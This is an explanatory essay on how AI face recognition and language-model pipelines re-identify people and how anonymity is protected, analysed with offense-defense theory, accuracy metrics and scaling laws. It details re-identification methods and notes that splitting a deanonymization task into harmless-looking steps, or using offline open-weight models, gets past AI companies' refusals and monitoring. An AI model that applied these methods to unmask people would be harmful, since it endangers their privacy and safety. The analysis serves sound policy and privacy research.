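# AI identification and anonymity protection: the offense-defense balance

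## What does it take to identify someone, and what protects anonymity?

Identifying someone means linking their identity to a trace they left, such as a photograph, a voice recording, a video of them walking or a piece of unsigned writing. Witnesses and detectives have always done this by eye and ear, and software now does much of it in bulk. Neural networks made face recognition far more accurate during the 2010s, and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have more recently begun to link anonymous online accounts to their owners. Researchers call this re-identification or deanonymization, and they also use these terms for linking two anonymous accounts that belong to the same person.

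The identifying party is whoever tries to attach an identity to a trace, such as a police force, a data broker, a stalker or a reporter. The protected person is whoever wants the trace to stay unnamed. The identifying party is the offense because it makes the attempt, and the protected person, along with any tools they use, is the defense. The offense-defense balance, a notion from security studies, compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to stop the attack. Machine-learning papers often reverse these labels. For example, *SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of tools against face recognition, calls the person who dodges the camera the "attacker".

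"Offense" here means trying to identify someone, whether or not the attempt is justified. A detective with a still from a security camera is on the offense, and so is a woman trying to learn who runs the account that harasses her. The person hiding may be a dissident or a bank robber. Even while campaigning against the technology in *Face recognition as a Trojan horse* (2025), AlgorithmWatch accepts that security agencies need effective legal powers to investigate crime.

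### One face or a million

Unlocking a phone with a face is verification, because the phone checks whether the face in front of it matches one stored face. Identification, also called search, starts without a claimed name. Hanaoka (2025) summarizes verification as "same person or not?" and search as "who? where? when?" in *FATE*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

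Verification and identification are technically similar, and Wenger and colleagues treat verification as identification against a database of one. Socially, they are very different, because a phone's owner has agreed to the check, while many identification systems run without the consent of the people in them. Searching a large database also creates many more opportunities for a false match by chance than a single comparison does, which becomes a serious problem in large crowds.

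To identify someone, a system compares an unknown trace against a set of known people, called the gallery or candidate pool. In a closed gallery, the person is certain to be in the set, so the system only has to find the right entry. In an open gallery, the person may be absent, so the right answer may be that nobody in the set matches. Grother, Micheals and Phillips (2003) showed in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics* that the open problem, which they called the watch list task, is the general case, because the system can err both by missing someone and by accepting the wrong person.

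*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) points out that most academic research assumes closed galleries, which always contain the person being searched for, while real deployments face open ones, which may not. It connects false arrests to searches for people who were not in the gallery. Some entry is always the closest match, so when the person is missing, the closest match is someone else.

### From trace to name

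Face recognition software first finds the face in an image, such as a frame from a shop's security camera, crops it, and evens out its size and angle. A neural network then converts the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers. Developers train the network, usually on millions of labelled faces, to produce similar lists for photos of the same person and dissimilar lists for photos of different people. Few operators need to train their own network, and Wenger and colleagues note that large companies and government agencies often buy or license one that is already trained.

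The operator has already built the gallery by running labelled photos through the same network. The photos may come from passports, driver's licenses or social media. The system measures the distance between the new embedding and each stored one and ranks the stored people by closeness. It names the best match only if the match's score reaches a minimum threshold that the operator chooses. Otherwise, it gives no name.

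Text can go through much the same steps. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for identifying online accounts. A language model first reads someone's posts and summarises whatever bears on identity, such as job, city, schooling and interests. A second model turns the summary into an embedding, which is used to search for the nearest candidates (a hundred in one experiment). Stronger models then pick the most likely person from this shortlist, or nobody, and attach a confidence score, which serves as the threshold. The pipeline relies mostly on what people write about, whereas stylometry, an older method, identifies writers by measurable habits of style.

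### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a system receives 200 photos. A hundred show people who are in its gallery, and a hundred show strangers to it. The results might look like this:

| | In the gallery (100) | Not in the gallery (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Right name | 70 | impossible |
| Wrong name | 5 | 5 |
| No answer | 25 | 95 |

Recall is the share of findable people whom the system names correctly, here 70%. The false positive identification rate is the share of people outside the gallery whom the system matches to someone, here 5%. Precision is the share of the names given that are correct, here 70 out of 80, or 87.5%.

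The operator can trade precision against recall by moving the threshold. A stricter threshold might yield 54 right names, three wrong names among the findable people and three among the strangers. Precision rises to 54 out of 60, or 90%, while recall drops to 54%. Researchers would report this as 54% recall at 90% precision. This format is useful because it sets how often the system may be wrong before measuring how many people it finds.

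Precision also depends on something the system does not control, namely how many strangers turn up. Go back to the looser setting and let 900 strangers through instead of 100. The system still names 70 people correctly and five wrongly among the findable, but at the same 5% rate it now also puts names on 45 strangers. Precision falls from 87.5% to 58%, although the software has not changed at all. Lermen and colleagues give the general formula:

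Precision = πR / (πR + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of traces whose owner is in the gallery, R is recall, M is the share of findable people who get a wrong name, and F is the false positive identification rate. The formula gives 87.5% when π is one half and 58% when π is one tenth.

Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent with web search the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. All of the users had publicly linked their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. Before the test, a language model removed the links and other direct identifiers from the profiles. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on 86 (these figures total 337, not 338). That is 67% recall at 90% precision. The test favored the agent in two ways. Everyone in it could be found, so precision was not lowered by wrong guesses about people who could not be, and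 the researchers themselves say that such profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

Operators choose the threshold largely based on who will check the results. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) describes a passport office that screens 10,000 applications a day for fraud and has the staff to review ten cases an hour. Working around the clock, the staff can review 240 cases a day, so the office might aim for a false positive identification rate of 2.4%. An investigator with a single photo from a bank robbery can set the threshold to zero. The software then returns a list of the closest candidates, however weak the resemblance, and a human examiner must decide whether any of them match. The false positive identification rate is then 100%, because even a photo of someone who is not in the database produces a list.

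Grother and colleagues prefer to report the miss rate (one minus recall) because more errors have worse consequences. A small drop in recall, from 98.5% to 97%, doubles the number of misses.

Standard accuracy tests also leave out people who are trying to hide. The international standard for biometric testing defines error measures like these but does not cover deliberate attacks, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue page *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting*. The attacker here is again the person in front of the camera. A low error rate on cooperative passport photos is therefore weak evidence of how well a system identifies someone who has altered the picture.

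### Protection by expense

Most anonymity has always depended on identification taking more effort than it is worth, as with a stranger in the background of a tourist's photo. *Obscurity* (Hartzog and Selinger, 2013) argues that information that is hard to obtain or understand is, to some degree, safe. Most people give up looking for it, though a determined searcher with the right tools will still get it.

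The work of gathering scattered public records can protect a person's privacy. US law calls this practical obscurity, and the Supreme Court recognised it in 1989. A CBS correspondent had asked for a man's rap sheet, the compiled record of his arrests. The Court let the government withhold it, although the correspondent could have collected the arrest information at local courthouses, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. The Department of Justice's *OIP Guidance* on the ruling quotes the Court's finding of a "strong privacy interest" in keeping compiled computerized information from disclosure.

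Crowds also protect anonymity. *The Case for Online Obscurity*, by Hartzog and Stutzman, attributes everyday obscurity to the limits of memory. It cites Robin Dunbar's estimate that a person can recognise about 2,000 others, so in any city nearly everyone is a stranger to nearly everyone else. By comparison, NIST tests face recognition on a gallery of 12 million.

Hartzog and Stutzman argue that online information is obscure when it lacks at least one of four things an outsider needs to find or understand it. Search engines may not index it. A password or privacy setting may block access. Nothing may tie it to a person, as when the writer uses a pseudonym. Or outsiders may lack the background to understand it, as with gossip about people they have never met. Hartzog and Stutzman distinguish obscurity from anonymity because an eavesdropper may know exactly who is speaking and still not understand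 the conversation.

A pseudonym is a fairly fragile form of anonymity. It hides a person's name but links their posts, and each post may add a detail about a job, a town or a film. People who rely on a pseudonym are counting on nobody combining those details.

If the expense of identifying people is what protects them, cheaper tools remove that protection even when the law and what people reveal stay the same. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) bases a legal argument on this point, comparing the costs of different ways to track a person's location. Gizmodo's *It's Insanely Cheap for Cops to Track Your Cell Phone* cites the paper's figures of up to $275 an hour for a covert car pursuit and as little as $0.04 an hour for tracking the suspect's phone, a ratio of nearly 7,000 to 1.

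Lermen and colleagues make the same case about pseudonyms. Their agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile, and they say it used signals that a skilled investigator would recognise. On their account, the models have made this work cheap enough to do to everyone, without exceeding the investigator's ability. The paper concludes that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users. The price is solid evidence for that conclusion, but the success rate is weaker evidence because of how the researchers had to choose their accounts.

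### Four ways to stay unnamed

Protections differ mainly in where they interrupt the path from trace to name.

A person can hide or alter the trace by wearing a mask, disguising their voice, rewriting text, or making small changes to a photo's pixels that a human viewer barely notices. Changing the system's input at the moment of recognition is called evasion. Changing pictures before anyone collects them, so that a system built on them later fails to recognise the person, is called poisoning. Most of the tools that Wenger and colleagues surveyed are designed for use against an operator who processes faces at scale and has no special interest in the person using the tool. They write that current tools will likely fail against somebody who hires a private investigator.

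Another approach is to limit what gets released. An individual can post less, and an institution can blur or withhold its data. Differential privacy is a form of blurring that uses a number called epsilon to set a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what is published. Lermen and colleagues object that the classical frameworks were designed for tables with rows and columns and do not account for a model that reads free text. Withholding the text would work, but people visit forums to read it.

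Restricting access to data and tools makes a trace harder to collect or search without changing the trace itself. Platforms can cap how fast anyone downloads user data, detect automated scraping and restrict bulk exports. AI companies can train models to refuse deanonymization requests and can watch for misuse. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about the AI companies' measures because their own pipeline consists of summarising, searching and ranking, and each step looks harmless alone. It may be more effective to restrict the gallery, the labelled images and recordings that a trace is compared against. These are slow to compile and costly to store, while cameras and code are cheap, according to a teaching page from Northeastern University. Face images are already less scarce, however, since Clearview AI has scraped more than three billion images from public sources, by the count that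 Wenger and colleagues cite.

Finally, a law can forbid using the technology. The EU's AI Act, for example, prohibits building face databases by scraping images from the internet. A ban requires no skill from the people it protects, but it leaves the technology in place and depends on the identifying party obeying or getting caught. It also offers little protection when the government is the one identifying people. AlgorithmWatch reports that Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, planned to use face recognition to identify and prosecute people who marched in Budapest's Pride parade, and credits protests across Europe with stopping him.

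## When does security theory say that attack beats defense?

The idea that attack can have a built-in advantage comes from the study of war, where scholars wanted to explain why states that prefer peace end up fighting. The classic statement is Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid foreign coasts and cut off colonies. Private life is mostly free of this problem. Jervis points out that bars on a person's windows alarm only criminals.

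The severity of the dilemma depends partly on whether attack or defense has the advantage. For Jervis, the offense has it when a state can destroy a rival's army and take its land more easily than it can defend its own. He divides this into two questions. The first, which mainly affects arms races, is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. The second, which mainly affects how quickly a crisis turns into a war, is whether it is better to strike first or wait to be attacked, given the forces both sides already have.

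People can misjudge the balance badly. Before 1914, European leaders remembered Bismarck's quick, easy victories and expected the next war to go the same way. Trenches and machine guns instead gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if the leaders had foreseen this, they would have hurried to dig in on their own side of the border.

### Turning the idea into a ratio

Later scholars mostly defined the balance by cost and treated timing as a separate subject. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) compares two of these definitions. Under Sean Lynn-Jones's 1995 definition, the balance is 3:1 if a state must spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann (1998) defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

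Lynn-Jones's version implies that the ratio stays the same at every level of spending, so if $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million, the same three-to-one ratio must hold for larger budgets. Glaser and Kaufmann tie the ratio to what a particular defender has spent, so it can change as budgets grow. Both versions treat success as all or nothing.

Garfinkel and Dafoe loosen both assumptions. They start with a function F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. Success can be a matter of degree, such as the area of land captured. For identification, it might be the number of people correctly named. They then define two measures:

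Ratio-for-success = D ÷ (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

Success-from-a-ratio = F(D ÷ R*, D)

The first measure fixes the attacker's level of success, S*, and compares the defender's spending with the least the attacker must spend to reach it. The second fixes the ratio of spending, R*, and gives the attacker's level of success. For both, a higher number means an easier attack, and both can change with D.

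Garfinkel and Dafoe allow investment to be measured in money, in capabilities such as armored divisions, or in lost utility, meaning how much worse off the investment leaves someone. Utility matters a great deal for anonymity, because people who stay off social media or keep quiet in a forum mostly give up things other than money.

### Can anyone measure it?

Some scholars doubt that the offense-defense balance explains as much as its proponents claim. In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber (2000) examined railroads, the artillery and small arms revolution, the tank and nuclear weapons, some of which are conventionally thought to have favored attack and others defense. Lieber concludes that technology can occasionally tip the balance, but that beliefs about the balance have had little effect on whether wars break out. This weakens the theory as an account of war, but it matters less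 for a study of identification, which relies only on the more modest claim that a technology can sometimes make one side's job easier.

Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, disputes many officials' assumption that attackers have the upper hand in computer security. She argues that most successful break-ins reflect bad management by the defenders and fairly simple goals by the attackers. Her test case is Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. She estimates that it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. Most of the attackers' cost was for skilled people and for intelligence about how Iranian engineers ran their centrifuges, much of which was not stored on any computer.

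Slayton also thinks that comparing costs alone is misleading. Each side valued Iran's nuclear program at much more than it spent, so the operation could be worthwhile for the attackers even though they spent more than the defenders. She would compare each side's benefit minus its cost, and only for a specific operation between specific adversaries. The longer article behind the brief, *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, also argues against judging the balance for cyberspace as a whole.

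Stuxnet may be a poor case to generalize from. Reviewing the article for ISSF, a forum on security studies, Brandon Valeriano called Stuxnet a likely outlier and the whole framework problematic, though he agreed with Slayton about the importance of skill. Even so, her insistence on judging specific cases suits identification well. A data broker who wants a million names at a few cents each and a secret police force that wants one dissident need separate assessments, even if they use the same software.

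### What happens when both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask something easier to answer than who is ahead. If attacker and defender both increase their spending, which of them gains?

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the problem with the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. France did not extend the line along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap when it invaded. Half a wall gives much less than half the protection of a whole one, because the attacker can go around it. They therefore think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

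Their model of software flaws shows the same effect in numbers. A program contains N flaws. The attacker and the defender both hunt for them, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. The model assumes that the two sides search independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that each unit of effort turns up one flaw on average until none are left. The attacker can then expect this many usable flaws:

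E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the chance that the defender has missed any given one. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Chance the defender missed each | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
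| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

At low effort the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more usable ones. Past the midpoint the defender has found so many that the attacker's discoveries are mostly worthless. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. The other measure shows the same pattern. To expect one usable flaw, an attacker needs 2 units of effort against a defender who has spent 5, but needs 5 units against a defender who has spent 8 and all 10 against one who has spent 9.

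An invasion works similarly. Suppose a border has ten points of attack, each point has room for at most one unit of an army's troops, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. If each side has one unit and the defender spreads its unit evenly, the attacker can send its whole unit to one point, where it faces a tenth of a unit, and most of it gets through. If each side has five units, the defender can put half a unit at every point. Even a full unit attacking one point then has only twice the defender's strength there, so nothing gets through.

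Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce this pattern. Fully protecting a point must stop any attack there. With enough money, the defender must be able to fully protect every point. With less money, there must be at least one point where the attacker is much stronger. And the attack as a whole must succeed if it works at any point and fail otherwise.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet the condition about protecting every point. A warship fires interceptors at incoming missiles, but some interceptors miss, and beyond a certain number they would get in one another's way. Suppose each interceptor stops its missile 80% of the time, and each missile that gets past hits the ship half the time. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten. The defense stops the same share of missiles in both cases, but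 the larger attack sinks the ship. In a contest like this, equal growth on both sides favors the attacker at every level.

In this model, the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, and automated tools might well make that happen. If programmers keep adding flaws, the defender has to find them faster than they appear. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that better tools act like bigger budgets, so cheap automation can move a contest along the curve without changing the rules. Whether that helps the attacker depends on where on the curve the contest starts.

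### Using the idea on AI and cyber conflict

Recent work on AI has mostly applied the concept to computer security, with mixed views of its usefulness. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one. For example, attackers need to succeed only once, but they also have to get through every layer of defense. Lohn expects AI to strengthen some of these arguments, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged. He doubts that a single balance can or even should be defined, since people use the term for money spent, damage done, political pressure and inconvenience. Published estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by a factor of up to a million. He would rather ask which way AI shifts the contest, and how to shift it toward defense.

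Few of Lohn's arguments in favor of defense carry over to anonymity. Companies design their own networks and can watch what happens on them, and the people who break in are usually acting illegitimately. A person in a crowd did not place the cameras and cannot see the search, and the searcher may be the police.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, accept the scaling argument but object that many defenders don't make the investment it assumes. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. Such firms have survived largely because skilled attackers are scarce and have had better targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove that protection by making each extra attack cheaper. Most people have similarly relied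 on practical obscurity and never spent anything on staying unidentified, so they don't benefit from the advantage defense has at high levels of investment.

In early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described the offense-defense balance in cybersecurity as critical but still shifting. The same AI system can find a flaw for someone who wants to exploit it and for someone who wants to fix it. Bengio and colleagues think the outcome depends partly on who gets access to models, which research receives funding, and what standards tools must meet before use. They also note that defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools but have no standard way to check AI tools yet, while attackers can use whatever works often enough. Someone hiding their identity needs the same reliability as these defenders, because a disguise has to work every time.

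### Four tests for identification

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any kind of trace and any kind of protection, although none of the authors was writing about putting names to faces or to anonymous posts.

The first is how much it costs to name one person, compared with protecting one. The identifying party's cost should be counted per correct name and include failed searches. Lermen and colleagues' agent cost $1 to $4 per profile, which at 67% recall comes to about $1.50 to $6 per correct name. If only one profile in ten had belonged to someone it could find, the cost at the same recall would have been roughly $15 to $60. For the protected person, the comparison should also count time and whatever they stop doing or saying. Slayton's point about value also applies, because an identifying party will stop when a name costs more than it is worth to them, and some names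 are worth a great deal.

Fixed costs complicate the comparison. An operator builds a gallery once and can use it to search for millions of people. A programmer can also write a protective tool once and give it away, but each user still has to learn about it, apply it and put up with its side effects.

A second test is how the ratio changes as both sides invest more. Anonymity resembles the software model if a person leaves a limited number of traces, can cover all of them, and is safe once they are covered. It resembles missile defense if every covered trace still has some chance of exposing the person. Suppose a tool protects any given photo 95% of the time, and its failures are independent. Someone who posts ten photos has about a 40% chance that at least one identifies them. With a hundred photos, the chance is over 99%. Better tools would help, but so would posting less, so a person's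 habits can decide which model fits.

Correlated searches might also help the defense here. A person who runs the identifying party's software on a draft post can see which clues it picks up and remove them before publishing. This works only if the person can get the same software, or something close to it.

The third test is the order of moves, including whether either side can undo one. Garfinkel and Dafoe deliberately leave this out. Like Glaser and Kaufmann, they treat the advantage of striking first as a separate subject, and their general model has a single round. They suspect that adding rounds would not usually change the basic pattern, but they had not explored this in depth. The order could matter more for identification, because traces last. Someone who poisons a photo must choose the alteration before posting it, while the operator can collect the photo, wait, and train a new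 system later. A mask worn in front of a camera has the same weakness if the operator keeps the footage.

People protecting their anonymity sometimes move last. If an operator rarely updates its identification system and outsiders can get a copy, people can privately test disguises against it until one works. Jervis makes the related point that a state able to survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does, while a vulnerable state has to act early and on poor information. People whose safety depends on anonymity are usually vulnerable in this way.

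Finally, a protection can fail if it depends on other people's cooperation. Sunglasses don't, but a pseudonymous writer may depend on friends to keep the account secret, on a forum to limit bulk downloads and on AI companies to make models that refuse to unmask people. Jervis illustrates the problem with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which the hunters eat well if everyone stays at their post, but all lose the stag if one of them runs after a rabbit. Refusals by AI companies have this weakness because, as Bengio and colleagues note, attackers can download capable open-weight models and run them offline, beyond any company's oversight.

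Depending on others for security can also be an advantage. Murphy and Stone observe that some of what large technology companies spend on security benefits their customers, such as people who use Apple devices. Similarly, a platform that stopped strangers from downloading its users' photos would protect millions of people who had never thought about face recognition. The benefit depends on how many parties have to cooperate and how much protection remains if one of them does not.

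### Where the comparison with war strains

An army can retake lost land, as the Allies did in France from 1944 after Germany overran it in 1940, but nobody can make a stalker forget a name. Switching to a new pseudonym protects only what a person writes from then on. The protected person therefore has to avoid identification at every attempt, for as long as the trace exists and the name matters. A success rate measured in a single test is weak evidence of whether they will stay anonymous for that long.

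However, the loss of anonymity is not always total. If one stalker learns a person's name, that person is still anonymous to everyone else, at least until the stalker publishes the name. But unlike lost territory, anonymity lost to the stalker cannot be won back.

A failed attempt to identify someone can also harm a person on neither side. An army that attacks in the wrong place mostly hurts itself, but an identifying party that picks the wrong face may get a stranger arrested. A simple ratio of the two sides' costs leaves out the harm to that stranger.

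The same person or organization can be on both sides. A woman trying to unmask her harasser may also be hiding her address from him, and a police force that searches faces also employs undercover officers whose faces other people can search. Easier identification can therefore both help and harm them, and which effect is larger depends on whether they have more to learn or more to hide. In Jervis's terms, wearing a mask is usually like putting bars on the windows, which protects the owner without threatening anyone else. Building a searchable gallery of faces is more like building a navy, because it makes everyone in the gallery less safe even if the owner wants it for protection.

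## Does identification still work when the crowd grows to millions?

Organisations that publish data about people often remove names, addresses and phone numbers and call the result anonymous. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) used 1990 US census data to estimate that 87% of Americans, or 216 million out of 248 million, probably had a unique combination of sex, date of birth and five-digit ZIP code (the US postcode). The share was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county. Hospital data without names often included sex, date of birth and ZIP code. So did voter lists, which do have names, and Sweeney bought the one for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20.

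Her estimate came from a simple count. People aged 19 to 24 have 4,380 possible combinations of sex and birth date (2 sexes × 6 years × 365 days). If a ZIP code had no more residents of that age than combinations, she counted all of them as probably unique, and otherwise none. This is generous, because birthdays bunch up by chance. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, assumed instead that births fall randomly across the year. If n residents of a ZIP code share a sex and a birth year, the expected share of them with a birthday to themselves is

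(364 ÷ 365)^(n − 1)

At Sweeney's cut-off, n is 365, and the formula gives 37% unique where her rule gives 100%. Golle's recount found that 61% of Americans were unique in 1990 and 63% in 2000. He could not explain the gap between his figures and Sweeney's and suspected the census tables, but the counting rule probably explains much of it. Uniqueness depends mostly on knowing the exact birth date. With only the month and year of birth, 4.2% of people were unique, and with only the year, 0.2%.

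A unique record stays anonymous until someone matches it to a second list that includes names. Schneier (2013) reports in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* that Sweeney later tried this on 579 volunteers in a genetics project who had given all three facts. She named 241 of them (42%) using voter rolls and other public records, and the project confirmed 97% of the names.

### Films and phone masts

A publisher can easily blur three facts, but records of behaviour are harder to blur because they contain so many. In October 2006 the film-rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Netflix assured subscribers that even if they knew all their own ratings, they probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the data. In *How To Break Anonymity of the Netflix Prize Dataset*, Narayanan and Shmatikov showed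 that an acquaintance who knew a few facts about a subscriber could find that subscriber's record.

Their program scored every subscriber's record on how well it matched what the searcher knew, such as roughly when the target rated a certain film and how highly. Obscure films counted for more than popular ones. The program picked the best record only if its score beat the runner-up's by more than 1.5 standard deviations, and otherwise gave no answer. Eight ratings with dates singled out 99% of subscribers, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings were enough for 68% of subscribers if the dates were accurate to within three days.

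Netflix had released only about an eighth of its subscribers' records, so the program also had to notice when its target was missing. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this by deleting the target's record and searching again, and the program usually reported no match. To find real people, they compared the data with public ratings on the film site IMDb. Out of respect for the site's terms, they used only a few dozen IMDb users. They found two very strong matches, 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next candidate. Nobody confirmed either match, so the exercise is a proof of concept and gives no success rate. In their retrospective *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) argue that coarsening a few attributes no longer protects anyone once a dataset has hundreds or thousands of observations per person.

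Location data is similar. De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people, with each point giving the hour and the nearest antenna. Four points were enough to single out 95% of the people. The share of people who were unique fell only as about the tenth root of the data's resolution, so data ten times coarser would still leave roughly 80% as many people unique.

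### Thirty-three bits

Few facts suffice because each one divides the crowd, and the divisions multiply. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, explains this with bits. A fact that splits a population in half carries one bit. A fact that is true of a share p of the population carries

bits = −log₂(p)

Each bit of information halves the number of candidates, and halving 8.6 billion people 33 times leaves one, so about 33 bits are enough to distinguish everyone alive. A birthday without the year gives 8.5 bits. In 2007, ZIP code 40203 in Louisville, Kentucky, had 452 residents out of a world population of about 6.6 billion, so knowing that someone lived there gave 23.8 bits. Together these make 32.3 bits, and the person's sex brings the total to 33.3, which is probably enough to identify them.

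The bits add up like this only if the facts are independent. Someone's star sign, for example, adds nothing once you know their birthday. The figure of 33 bits is also overused. *33 Bits of Nonsense* (2011), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticizes people for citing it to argue that virtually all information is personally identifiable. Thirty-three bits is a minimum, and it is enough only if the facts divide the population evenly and the searcher can connect them to a name.

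### Why accuracy falls as the gallery grows

Faces, voices and writing styles vary from one occasion to the next, so an identification system has to look for the closest match instead of an exact one. Each person added to the gallery (the set of people searched) is another stranger who might resemble the sample more closely than the right person does. Suppose each stranger independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of this. The right person then ranks first 99% of the time in a gallery of 100 people, 37% of the time in a gallery of 10,000, and almost never in a gallery of 100,000. A test on 100 volunteers would show almost none of this decline.

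How fast the share of identifiable people falls as a dataset grows has to be measured, and one method of estimating it has exaggerated the decline. El Emam, who doubted the location studies, estimated that four location points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of roughly 20 million. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested his method on phone records from a million people. Starting from 200,000 of them, the method predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million, but the true figure was about 70%. The method assumes that each person is either unique or matches exactly one other person.

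Farzanehfar and colleagues built a model from people's daily rhythms, how often they used their phones and where the antennas stood. It estimates that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. They also proved that uniqueness declines more and more slowly as a dataset grows, so extending the slope at one million people in a straight line gives a lower bound on uniqueness in larger datasets. At 60 million, that bound is only 22% for four points but 87% for five. *There goes Wally* (2018) also found that the movements of tens of millions of people in one country were highly unique.

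### A law for predicting the decline

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, offer a general way to forecast from a small test how correctness declines as the crowd grows. Correctness (κ) is the share of people in a closed gallery whom a technique identifies correctly.

The analysis starts with exact matching, the method Sweeney used in 1997 to find the medical data of the governor of Massachusetts. People with identical facts form a group, and the searcher has to guess among them. If a gallery has five people, two of them unique and three identical, the searcher gets on average 1 + 1 + (3 × ⅓) = 3 of the five right, so correctness (κ) is 60%. Each group yields one right answer on average, whatever its size, so κ equals the number of groups divided by the number of people. To forecast κ, one has to forecast how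 many new groups appear as the gallery grows.

For this Rocher and colleagues use a statistical model called the Pitman-Yor process. After n people have formed K groups, the next person starts a new group with probability (α + dK) ÷ (n + α), and otherwise joins an existing one, most likely a large one. The expected correctness is

κ(n) = (1 ÷ nd) × [Γ(1 + α) Γ(n + d + α) ÷ (Γ(d + α) Γ(n + α)) − α]

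where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. Since α and d mean little on their own, Rocher and colleagues convert them into two parameters that are easier to interpret:

h = [ψ(α + 1) − ψ(1 − d)] ÷ ln 2

γ = [ψ(1) − ψ(1 − d)] ÷ [ψ(α + 1) − ψ(1 − d)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ. The entropy, h, is the average number of bits the trace reveals. The tail complexity, γ, describes how unevenly people differ in distinctiveness. When γ is near 0, the sizes of the groups of lookalikes fall geometrically from largest to smallest. When it is near 1, there are a few big groups and a very long tail of rare types.

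The second parameter matters a great deal. Putting h = 20 bits into the formula gives these values of κ:

| People in the gallery | γ = 0 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 63% |
| 1 million | 58% | 38% |
| 1 billion | 0.4% | 23% |

The technique with γ = 0 looks nearly perfect in a laboratory but is useless at the scale of the world's population. The other technique does poorly even in a small trial, because some people have many lookalikes, but it can still find unusual people in a crowd of any size. Someone who compared the two on 1,000 volunteers would therefore choose the wrong one for mass surveillance.

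To fit the law, a researcher measures κ in at least two small galleries and finds the h and γ whose curve fits best, giving more weight to the larger galleries. If a technique is right for 99% of people in a gallery of 100 and 80% in a gallery of 1,000, the law predicts about 21% in a gallery of 10,000. The mathematics covers only exact matching. For faces or writing, Rocher and colleagues have no proof that the formula applies and rely on how well it fits.

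They tested it on 476 curves. Of these, 400 came from tables of facts such as census answers (150 of the tables were synthetic), 18 from long lists such as shopping orders or installed apps, and 58 from machine-learning systems that recognise faces, texts, movements or patterns of phone contact. They fitted the law to a small part of each gallery and compared its forecast with the measured result for the whole. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

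| Part of the gallery used for fitting | Tables of facts | Long lists | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| 1% | 12.2 | 10.4 | 18.3 |
| 0.1% | 29.0 | 32.6 | 23.4 |

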